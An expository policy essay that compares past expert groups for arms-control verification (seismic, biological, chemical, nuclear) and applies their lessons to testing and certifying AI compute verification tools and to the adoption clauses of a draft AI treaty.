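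The 1991 test showed the drawbacks of having several centres process the same data. The centres exchanged and compared their results every day, but all four reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Most bulletins came out a day or two behind the seven-day schedule, and a few were at least 15 days late. Stations reported about 65,000 signals over 42 days, and the centres failed to match more than half of them, over 750 a day, to any event. The experts concluded that a treaty system should have only one data centre.

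They also needed better software to match signals from the same tremor across stations. The usual method started with a trial location and searched for combinations of signals that fitted it. In 1989 NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre, developed a method that places a grid of points over the area, with 2,562 points for the whole globe. For each point and moment, the program adds up the signals that arrived when waves from that point should have reached each station. If enough signals match, the program records an event, which an analyst then checks.

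Governments were already negotiating the test-ban treaty when the third test reached full scale in January 1995. The United States hosted the data centre, which had about 50 staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. After a year and a half, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) concluded that a single centre could collect and analyse the expected volume of data on time. The system still needed better data security and calibration. Some stations had contributed a great deal without meeting the group's strict technical requirements, so the experts recommended a full review of them.

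Under their mandate, as the Acronym Institute reproduces it, the negotiators were to take the group's work into account. They adopted its main ideas: one data centre, primary stations that transmit continuously, and a larger set of auxiliary stations that transmit on request. By August 1996, 32 of the 50 planned primary stations and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones were already taking part in the test. The auxiliary share was low because the negotiators wanted more even coverage and too many volunteers were in North America, Europe and Australia. The American centre kept running until early 2000, and the United States gave its software to the treaty's preparatory commission in Vienna.

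The group largely avoided the most sensitive question, which was how to tell an explosion from an earthquake in the data it collected. It had not yet studied this by 1991, fifteen years after its creation. Experts from rival states probably found it easier to cooperate because they never had to accuse anyone. Under the treaty, the Vienna centre similarly supplies data and leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

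### The Joint Verification Experiment

Verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons posed a different problem, because scientists had to estimate the size of an explosion from far away. The young, active rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the old, stable rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. Anyone who ignored this difference would greatly overestimate the size of Soviet explosions.

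In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion on its soil, as a step towards new verification protocols. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American team used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the scientists calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened.

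The two explosions had similar yields, but a seismic station in Norway measured a magnitude of 5.1 for Nevada and 6.9 for Semipalatinsk. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the ground motion, so the Soviet explosion looked about 60 times as strong after correction for distance. Part of the gap was probably specific to that station, because the ground there focuses signals from Kazakhstan. Ringdal and colleagues report that a different wave, which travels through the Earth's crust, gave a better yield estimate, one consistent with Soviet compliance.

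The companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions entered into force in December 1990, just over two years after the 1988 trial. Its protocol, reproduced by the Conference on Disarmament (1991), lets each side measure the shock wave on site for any explosion with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The trial had let both governments see what such a visit involved before the protocol gave them the right to make one.

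### The biological experts and the failed protocol

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention gave their experts much less time. VEREX, the group that studied verification methods in 1992–93, met for about eight weeks over four sessions. Its *Report* (1993) identifies 21 possible measures.

The measures ranged from monitoring scientific publications and satellite surveillance to interviewing staff, taking samples and installing permanent instruments in a plant. The experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would endanger trade secrets. They found that no measure was sufficient alone but that some combinations could be more useful. For example, a satellite image of a factory reveals little about what is in its tanks, but inspectors could compare it with the owner's declaration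 and then with what they see on a visit.

VEREX, which included the United States, adopted its report by consensus, according to a summary by the US arms control agency posted by FAS (1993). The group had assessed its measures mostly on paper. Canada and the Netherlands carried out a trial inspection at a vaccine plant, but no large group of countries had run a complete system together, which the seismic experts had done. VEREX therefore could not say how often inspectors would find a hidden weapons programme or wrongly suspect a vaccine maker.

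The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) called the conference the first chance to bring political considerations into the report. The parties created a new group to draft a legally binding instrument. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, allowed the group to use VEREX's measures "as appropriate" and required measures to be reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible.

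In spring 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, presented a compromise draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept some visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, because so much biological equipment has both peaceful and military uses. He also argued that visits could expose secrets of American companies and of the country's defences against biological attack, and that the protocol could weaken export controls. The United States believed that redrafting could not fix these faults.

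Supporters of the protocol replied that it was never meant to catch every cheat. They argued that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier, and that investigations would give governments a way to pursue suspicions, which the convention itself barely did. They also said that hosts could restrict what visitors saw and that chemical companies already accepted more intrusive inspections. Some added that American negotiators had helped to weaken the measures that their government now called ineffective.

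The American argument was strong about small secret laboratories, which visits to declared sites would rarely find. The dispute about commercial secrets was easier to test. Several governments had run practice visits during the negotiations and reported that companies could protect their information. But these were mostly national exercises, and the United States did not accept them as proof. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year.

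### The chemical convention's standing board

The Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives advice continuously. Governments nominate candidates, and the OPCW's Director-General appoints 25 of them for three-year terms. Members can serve two terms in a row. They serve as individuals, which makes them more independent than the seismic experts, who came to Geneva as members of national delegations.

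The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board advises the Director-General, who can act alone on matters such as staff training or laboratory methods. Only the parties can change what states must declare or accept, and they are free to disregard the Board's advice. In 2013 the Board reported that it had too little information to comment on the Novichok nerve agents. It advised on new types of nerve agent in 2018, after the Salisbury poisoning. Secrecy about the agents had limited what the Board could say, and governments did not list them until the attack prompted them to.

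The Board recommended a temporary working group on AI without waiting for an attack. The Director-General set up the group, which began work on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Its four subgroups covered predicting and producing chemicals, data reliability, combining data from different sources, and simulation and training, according to OPCW slides (2026). The group also considered signs of misuse and tools that could help the inspectorate. Its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026.

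The Director-General could use such advice to improve the software staff use to analyse declarations. A new AI-equipped instrument for use in factories would still need to be on the approved equipment list.

### Practising for nuclear disarmament

No treaty yet requires inspectors to watch a state dismantle a nuclear warhead, but governments have been preparing methods for this. Inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a warhead, and that nobody diverts its nuclear material, without learning how the weapon works. Britain and Norway began joint research on this in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and British experts playing the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source replaced the warhead's nuclear material, so both teams could practise without risking real secrets.

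The United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014, and about 30 countries have taken part. The partnership divided a warhead's dismantlement into 14 steps, from removing it from its missile or aircraft to disposing of its parts, and studied how inspectors could monitor them. In 2019 partners tested radiation detectors on plutonium at a Belgian research centre. France and Germany ran mock dismantlements at Jülich, in Germany, in 2019 and 2022. Inspectors tried to keep track of all the radioactive material without entering the room where the hosts took the mock warhead apart.

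By 2026 the partnership had developed detailed procedures and tried them out, but no government had agreed to apply them to its own warheads under a treaty. Russia and China sent observers in the early years but did not become partners. Inspectors have therefore practised mainly with hosts who wanted the exercise to succeed, which is poor preparation for a host who wants to conceal something.

The United Nations has brought in more of the nuclear-armed states. The General Assembly voted 175 to none to create an expert group on disarmament verification, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). The group met in 2018 and 2019 and included experts from Russia, China and the United States. A second group worked from 2021 to 2023. Both adopted reports by consensus, agreeing on general principles and on the value of further work, but neither chose or tested a verification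 method.

Brazil and Norway have since proposed a more technical UN group modelled on the seismic experts. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* explains that the group would develop approaches to verification but not design a system for a particular treaty. The group's sponsors stress that its research is neither a substitute for disarmament nor a precondition for it. States without nuclear weapons have reason to want that assurance, because a nuclear-armed state could otherwise delay disarmament until the experts had solved every problem.

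The limited task makes it easier for governments to agree to set up the group, but harder for the group to finish any work. The seismic experts knew from the start that their system had to detect underground explosions anywhere in the world. Disarmament experts do not know whether a future treaty will require counting warheads, tracking them through dismantlement or measuring plutonium stocks, each of which would need different equipment.

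### Dates, signals and political will

Expert groups may succeed when their findings inform a decision that has a deadline. The third seismic test fits this explanation, because the experts ran it while governments were trying to finish the test-ban treaty by 1996. But the group had already worked for more than 17 years without such a deadline, and it had designed the basic system by 1978.

The biological talks had target dates too. VEREX reported to a special conference, and the negotiators who followed it aimed to finish before the review conference of 2001. In *Article IX*, Kenyon, Pearson and Sims saw "a clear political will" to meet that target. The talks still produced no treaty, while the seismic group did much of its best work without a deadline.

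The physical signal explains more of the difference. Waves from an underground explosion cross borders whether or not the host cooperates, while a factory making biological weapons may look much like one making vaccines. Seismologists could also test their networks on earthquakes, which happen every day, because a network that can locate earthquakes can locate explosions too. Biologists had no comparable source of test data for detecting secret weapons factories. Disarmament experts have partly solved this problem by using mock warheads, and AI test sites could stage violations for the same purpose.

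Politics changed between the late 1970s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a test ban, and 1996, when one was adopted. The Soviet Union had become more open, the Cold War had ended and most nuclear powers had stopped testing. Seismic waves were just as strong in the 1970s, so their strength does not explain the different outcomes. Political change hurt the biological protocol, which lost American support after a new president took office in January 2001.

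Political will is hard to measure in advance, as the optimism about the biological protocol showed, and it does not explain why one technology was readier than another. Ringdal (1996) attributes seismic monitoring's lead over the treaty's three other technologies largely to the expert group. He was the group's scientific secretary for twenty years, so he was not a neutral judge, but the seismic network was already producing daily bulletins by 1996. The other technologies entered the treaty without a comparable group behind them, which shows that governments that want an agreement will accept methods they have tested less.

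Governments seem to have used the experts' results only when politics allowed. How thoroughly the experts could test their methods before then depended on the physical signal. The date mattered mainly at the end, when the experts had to turn a long research programme into a working network. A treaty cannot create political will, but it can keep a technical group working until governments are ready to act, as the open-ended mandate of 1979 did for the seismologists.

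## When an AI verification tool would count as proven

If a treaty duty starts once an AI verification tool is "validated", the parties need to agree in advance on what a tool must do to pass. Seismologists tested their networks on earthquakes, but AI has no equivalent, so testers would have to stage violations and count how many a tool catches. They would then have to judge how far the results apply to a government that carefully hides what it is doing.

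### Six candidate tools

Most proposals focus on chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of them and they are easier to count than data or software. The main candidates are these:

- A chip register records each AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors visit to count the chips and confirm that none have left.
- A location check sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server that asked.
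- Power meters and network taps observe a data centre without relying on its chips. A meter indicates how hard the chips are working, and a tap records the data passing through a cable.
- Re-running checks what the owner says its chips computed. The other side picks some of the declared computations at random, and a separate computer repeats them to see whether the results match.
- An on-chip mechanism is a security feature, built into or added to a chip, that reports or limits what the chip does.
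- A mutually checked data centre is a small computing site that both sides have inspected. Software there can examine one side's secret records and give the other side only an agreed answer.

The tools depend on one another. Re-running work requires a secure place to do it and a complete record of what the chips sent and received, which taps can supply. All the tools need a reliable register, because a tap in a declared data centre provides no information about chips elsewhere.

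### How ready they are

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that data-centre rules could become verifiable, assuming five years of serious effort. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six layers of verification. Three use technology and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The researchers expected that states could probably get around the technical layers until research had advanced substantially.

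The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published a similar assessment, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). It found that most approaches needed years of work, but that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated 20 mechanisms and concluded that those a treaty would need most were the least mature.

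| Tool | Readiness in 2024–2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Inspections possible now, register in the near term | A full record of chips already sold |
| Location checks | Near term, using software | Stronger protection for the secret key that identifies each chip |
| Power meters | Usable now for rough detection | Published false alarm rates |
| Network taps | Designs and early trials | Assurance that taps are correctly installed, and coverage inside the data centre |
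| Re-running | Exact matches shown for trained models in June 2026 | A secure place to do it, and tests against cheating |
| On-chip mechanisms | Research stage | Prototypes secure enough for a treaty, then years of replacing chips |
| Mutually checked data centre | Design stage | Equipment that neither side has to take on trust |

A register would be easiest to keep for new chips, because very few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

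Location checks look cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that they would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, taps at the boundary of a data centre would also be inexpensive, at under 0.01 per cent of the site's cost. Much more data flows between the chips inside, so tapping that traffic is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record traffic without a processor that both sides must trust, but the design is still schematic.

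Re-running made the clearest progress in 2026. Chips round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. An owner whose results did not match could blame rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the repeated results can match exactly if the checker knows the hardware, the software versions, the model, how the work was divided among the chips and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes while the model is running, so that is the only extra number the owner would have to log. The demonstration covered inference (running a finished model) but not training.

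### Where the estimates disagree

Forecasts for on-chip mechanisms differ by several years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years before enough chips have the feature. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Much of the difference comes from the time needed to replace chips, which fitting the mechanism to existing ones would avoid. Scher and Thiergart also assumed that someone would do the work, and more than a year later Ansari still placed such devices in the research stage.

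Researchers also disagree about whether inspectors could already control declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect they could, because if other tools leave doubt, inspectors can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off. Ansari rated tools that check chips while they keep running, which is much harder. Switching chips off is useful as a last resort, but few governments would accept it as the normal way to resolve doubts.

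Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centres the weakest point. They cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding hidden data centres. This works better for chips not yet made than for the million or so that may already be missing from the records.

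*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a more recent paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), is cautious about all of these methods, which it divides into oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will require more testing involving public authorities and industry.

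### Pilots and test sites

Two small companies are building pilots on real AI hardware. Amodo Design is combining network taps with a method for re-running inference on its rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also studying power analysis and ways to prove a computer's memory has been wiped. Its results so far concern components. Its *Network Traffic Hashing*, for example, reports how fast different processors can compute short digital fingerprints of passing data.

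The other pilot includes deliberate attacks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a system on two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses the servers for its ordinary work. The system has to check where the chips are, what work they are doing and which model they have loaded. Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute plans the attacks without telling Lucid beforehand what they will be. Before testing began, the two agreed to publish the results, including failures.

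Lucid has set targets for the system, which must estimate computing work from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent, detect chips moved without permission, and detect network traffic above an approved level. Lucid must also fix every serious security flaw that the attackers find. These targets are useful, but they include no maximum false alarm rate. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, a 10 per cent error could equal the work of 1,000 chips, so a power meter would need support from other tools.

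Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are far fewer than a leading AI cluster has, that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot check undeclared chips. It calls the result "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also reports that Amodo's review of the field rated several parts of re-running as behind schedule, including the security of the computers that repeat the work, and found that attack testing of re-running had not started. Lucid hopes to close some of these gaps within 18 months.

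Other researchers can apply to use a second site, in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Access is free for qualified researchers who commit to publishing their findings, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*. The site has one equipment cabinet and may not have AI chips, so it is better suited to testing meters, cables and access controls than a whole verification system.

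### What the tool has to detect

The parties have to define a violation before anyone can measure a detection rate. Nuclear safeguards again provide a model. The standard agreement calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the IAEA has defined both phrases with numbers. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If either material has not been in a reactor, the goal is to detect its diversion within one month. The agency has traditionally planned for a detection probability of about 90 per cent where it wants high assurance, with a false alarm probability of 5 per cent or less.

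These figures are planning goals and don't guarantee that inspectors would catch nine cheats out of ten. But they help engineers design a measurement and show governments what they are paying for.

AI has no agreed significant quantity or time limit for detection. The quantity might be a certain amount of computing used for a forbidden training run, and the time limit would have to be shorter than the run. The chosen size determines which tools can pass. The satellite program did well at 10,000 chips, but one draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. A certificate should therefore state what the tool can detect, for example "a training run on at least 1,000 H100 chips, within two weeks". The test would cover detection, false alarms, protection of secrets and resistance to cheating.

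### Detection rate

Suppose a tool must catch at least 95 per cent of violations, and the parties want 95 per cent confidence that it does. It passes if it catches all of 59 staged violations. A tool that caught only 95 per cent of violations would have about a 4.9 per cent chance (0.95^59) of catching all 59, and a worse tool would have a lower chance. With 58 trials the chance is just above 5 per cent, which is too high. To show a detection rate of 99 per cent with the same confidence, the tool must catch all of 299 staged violations.

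Requiring a perfect score also fails many good tools. A tool that catches 99 per cent of violations has only about a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a miss. The parties could instead allow one miss in 93 trials, which gives the same confidence and raises that tool's chance of passing to about 76 per cent. They should also limit the number of attempts, because a tool that catches exactly 95 per cent has about a 39 per cent chance of getting at least one perfect score if its maker can run the 59 trials ten times.

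The trials must be independent. If testers stage the same violation 59 times on one server in one afternoon, they mostly learn about that server. The trials need to cover different sites, models and workloads, and the people operating the tool should not know which runs are violations.

Few published results meet this standard. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power and network use. But accuracy combines misses and false alarms in one number. If 90 per cent of the sample were training runs, a program that always answered "training" would be 90 per cent accurate, even though it couldn't tell training from other work. The owners of the computers were also cooperating.

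### False alarm rate

If inspectors check 1,000 compliant sites once a month with a tool that has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, they will get 120 false alarms a year. About every three days, they will have to investigate a government or company falsely accused of breaking a treaty.

Real violations could easily get lost among them. Suppose five of the 1,000 sites cheat all year and the tool detects each violation 95 per cent of the time. The 60 checks at those sites will produce about 57 correct alarms, while the honest sites produce about 119 false ones. About two alarms in three will be false, even though the tool seems very accurate.

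Inspectors could respond to each alarm with a second check. If errors are independent, this cuts the 120 false alarms to about one a year and lowers the detection rate from 95 to 90 per cent. But errors may not be independent, because an unusual cooling system that causes a false alarm on a power meter once will probably cause one again. The second check should therefore use a different method, such as re-running some of the site's declared work.

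The false alarm rate must be measured in separate trials on honest workloads. A tool must complete 299 honest runs without an alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 12 false alarms a year in the example, it must complete 2,995. Honest runs are easier to obtain than staged violations because data centres produce them all day, so the parties could reasonably set a strict limit. Ansari found no published study that measured false alarms for power-based detection of AI training.

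Frequent false alarms also help a state that cheats, because it can blame a malfunction and the others may believe it. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a failed match does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of investigations, each revealing more than the last, that ends with a finding of either technical error or bad faith.

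### Protection of secrets

AI companies and armed forces will not accept a tool that exposes their models, data or users. In Cankaya's design, confidential records never leave the owner's site. The other side receives only digital fingerprints of the records and later picks some records at random for examination. Three sets of computers, one from each side and one from a third party, examine those records in isolation and release an answer only if their results match.

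Nuclear laboratories have built simpler devices on the same principle. One, called CIVET, used jointly developed software on simple hardware to analyse radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether the object had passed.

The size of an answer limits how much it can reveal. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so a system that gave a million such answers a day could reveal at most 125 kilobytes daily. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 22,000 years. But 125 kilobytes is enough to describe a valuable training method, so the system should combine its results into one answer per site per day.

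This limit covers only the official answer. A device can also leak information through heat, radio waves or timing, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter in the room where computers examine the secret records. Testers could place invented secrets in the system and have a skilled team try to recover them from everything the device emits. The state that owns the real secrets should have a large role in designing this test, since it has the strongest reason to find a leak.

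### Resistance to a determined cheat

Success in 59 trials shows how a tool performs against the kinds of violation that testers thought of. Suppose they stage ten kinds and the tool catches every one. A state that wants to cheat will look for an eleventh, which the tool might miss every time. The 95 per cent figure holds only if future violations resemble those in the trials, and more trials of the same ten kinds would not show whether the tool can catch an eleventh.

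As Cankaya notes, a state could also rehearse in secret on a copy of the equipment and wait to cheat until its method worked reliably. A cheat who wants to stay hidden must succeed every time, which gives the inspecting side one advantage. If each month of cheating carried an independent 10 per cent risk of exposure, the chance of detection would be about 72 per cent after one year and 92 per cent after two. But a method that has worked in many rehearsals will probably work every month, so the risk may hardly grow with time.

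A second tool helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent tools that each catch 80 per cent of violations together catch 96 per cent. But if both work from the same list of declared sites, neither will find a chip at an undeclared site. Baker and colleagues make their verification layers largely independent for this reason.

The parties can specify how hard testers must try to defeat the tool, though they cannot express its resistance to cheating as a percentage. The testers should have the full design, copies of the equipment, an agreed budget and enough time, and nobody from the company that built the tool should choose their methods. A fair certificate might then state that two expert teams worked for a year and found no successful attack, but this would not guarantee that a national intelligence agency with ten times the staff would also fail.

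### Why approval has to expire

A tool can pass an honest test and still become unreliable. Intel built a protected area called SGX into its processors to keep data safe even from a computer's owner. According to Ansari, researchers repeatedly found flaws in it after it went on sale. Intel could fix some of them with updates, but a flaw in the hardware itself may remain until someone replaces the chip.

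If experts had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a serious flaw in an approved tool, the chance that they would find none would be 81 per cent over two years and 59 per cent over five. The true annual chance is unknown and would differ between a simple power meter and a complex processor, but approving a tool with no end date means assuming that the chance is zero.

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a tool approved for sites with 10,000 chips may later have to work at sites with 1,000. New chips draw power differently and run different software. Each certificate should therefore name the chips, software versions and minimum site size it covers, and last for a fixed period such as two years. A new generation of chips or a confirmed flaw should prompt a retest before the certificate expires.

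Because certificates expire, a state that dislikes a tool could delay the new test until the old certificate runs out. A backstop, such as more frequent inspections, should then take effect so that the state would have little to gain from the delay.

### Who could run the tests

A company should not certify its own product. Lucid's arrangement avoids this by having one organisation build the system and another attack it. Few governments would accept a certificate from a rival's laboratory, so for a treaty, teams from both sides would have to take part.

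Under a mutual agreement, each country would use the tool to check the other and would also be subject to it. A Chinese or American team that found a flaw might therefore be tempted to keep it secret for its own government to use. A third team from a country outside the rivalry would make secrecy riskier, since it might find and report the same flaw. The organisers could also pay a large reward for each flaw reported. They should give the builders time to repair a flaw before publishing its details, but publish the number of successful attacks straight away.

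Each side could bring its own measuring equipment to a site in a third country and run the same trials from a protocol fixed in advance. Each government could then check the counts itself, and the host would only have to secure the site and stage the violations without telling either team when. The joint nuclear and seismic trials showed that rival governments can accept results when their own scientists helped produce them.

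Governments can start with some institutions they already have. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. The national institutes have experience testing AI models, but they would need more specialists in chips, networks and physical security.

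Finding enough qualified people on both sides may be harder than finding a site. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley that drew about 40 people from a field that was still tiny. The participants found essentially no community in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties. Shih and colleagues' paper suggests that this has begun to change, but Chinese engineers would need to build and attack systems themselves before their government could rely on the results.

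## Clauses of this kind in AI treaty drafts and AI laws

No treaty yet lets inspectors check what AI chips are doing, so the most detailed adoption clauses for AI are in model treaties written by researchers. The fullest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper proposes halting progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), which the institute's staff believe could cause human extinction.

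The draft bans training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for some leading open models of 2025, and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a declared site, and governments have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them under monitoring.

### Who would choose the methods

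Under Article VII, the parties accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared sites without agreeing on particular tools. A Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, chooses and updates the methods. The article gives six examples: inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, owners' declarations, and re-running declared work. The list is open-ended because the researchers expect AI to change quickly, perhaps in ways that defeat a method. Most of these tools are not yet ready for use in a treaty, so the clause would matter as soon as the agreement took effect.

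The technical body answers to an Executive Council, whose only members initially are the United States and China. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. If France or India joined the agreement, it would have to admit any tool that neither the United States nor China had vetoed.

The draft leaves the procedure for adopting a method unclear. Article VII lets the technical body "determine" methods, but under Article III it only "proposes" changes. Article XIV, on revision, lets the body change methods subject to the Council's veto, which suggests that a change takes effect unless one of the two powers stops it. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so inspectors might install a new sensor in a hundred data centres and have to remove it a year later.

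The Director-General, who heads the technical body, is a less obvious weak point because all proposals for new methods go through this official. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for a four-year term. If the United States and China could not agree on a successor, it would be unclear whether anyone could propose new methods. A clause letting a deputy act until the Council made an appointment could have avoided this.

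### Thirty days without approval

The Director-General may immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them, so either power can end them by withholding its consent.

The drafters wanted this power because AI research moves quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. Sixteen H100 chips, a cluster small enough that nobody has to monitor it, would need about two years for a training run of 10^24 operations. If the trend continued, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 27 days three years later. The draft also restricts research to slow this trend, but Scher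 and colleagues doubt that the restrictions would stop all progress.

The thirty-day rule does not cover verification methods. If a laboratory found a flaw in an approved camera, the Director-General could lower the monitored cluster size immediately but would have to replace the camera through the ordinary procedure. It is also unclear whether the Director-General could reissue the same urgent change on day 31. If so, a temporary power could become permanent without the Council's approval.

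### Chips stay off until inspectors can check them

Paragraph 3 of Article VII is stricter about gaps in verification. It requires owners to switch off their hardware if the technical body judges that current methods cannot give "sufficient assurance" that the hardware is not doing forbidden work. Inspectors then keep checking that it stays off.

Under the test-ban treaty, a state can go on with whatever the existing network misses if governments adopt nothing new. Article VII reverses this usual default by stopping the activity until someone can verify it. An owner who wants to use the chips therefore has a strong reason to help develop an acceptable verification tool, and a government that delays adopting one keeps its own data centres idle.

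Article VI applies the same principle to factories. Where the technical body cannot track new AI chips, production halts until the body declares that acceptable measures are in place. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, so if the body found even once that it could not adequately track TSMC's chips, much of the world's production of them could stop.

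The technical body has some milder options. It may, for example, limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training with the methods of 2025 needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data centre with slow connections could still run finished models for users but could not easily train a large one. The body may also use more automatic equipment and give foreign inspectors less access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres.

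The switch-off rule may not bind the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because each can veto "decisions by the CTB" (the technical body). The drafters would have to choose whether a finding that a method is inadequate counts as a decision. If it does, China could veto a shutdown in Shanghai and the United States one in Virginia, and the rule would apply fully only to other countries. If the finding is a technical assessment that nobody can veto, the rule is very strong, and both powers would probably object to it during negotiations.

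### Three objections to the switch-off rule

The most obvious problem with idling a data centre is the cost. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 chips would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips had a useful life of four years, each idle day would waste about $2.1 million of their purchase price, not counting the building, staff or lost business. Hospitals and companies that relied on the data centre would lose services even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

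The researchers accept that their agreement would be expensive and would mean giving up some benefits of AI. They consider unmonitored chips too dangerous to allow, so they argue that the alternative to monitored chips is no chips at all. On their assumptions, the rule lets the world keep as much computing as it can check. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower would want inspectors to show that a site was suspicious before closing it.

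The rule also gives the technical body a great deal of power. The draft does not define "sufficient assurance" by a detection rate, a limit on false alarms or an independent test. No method is perfect, so a cautious official could always ask for more evidence, and would be blamed more for a missed violation than for an idle data centre. An owner has no stated right to see the reasons for a shutdown, appeal it or have it reviewed within a set time. The Council can recall the Director-General, but that also seems to need both members' agreement.

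A rival might exploit the same vagueness. If the technical body approved a new method that would let several Chinese data centres restart, the United States could veto it to keep them shut down, and China could do the same in return. The side with more chips would lose more from such vetoes, so the rule might encourage that side to show restraint and the other to obstruct.

The third objection is that the draft demands much from governments that have little say in it. The Council can amend the agreement by consensus among its own members, and the amendment then takes effect for all parties. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on changes. They also lack most of the usual protections against open-ended commitments. A state may leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and its equipment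 for making advanced chips, or have them disabled. After it leaves, other parties may use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force if they have credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues argue that the United States and China would have disproportionate influence over any AI agreement, and that fewer decision-makers can act faster. They expect other states to join once leaders understand the danger. They concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. A legislature would have to accept foreign inspectors, undefined verification methods and possible shutdowns in a single vote, and the United States would also give up its lead in AI.

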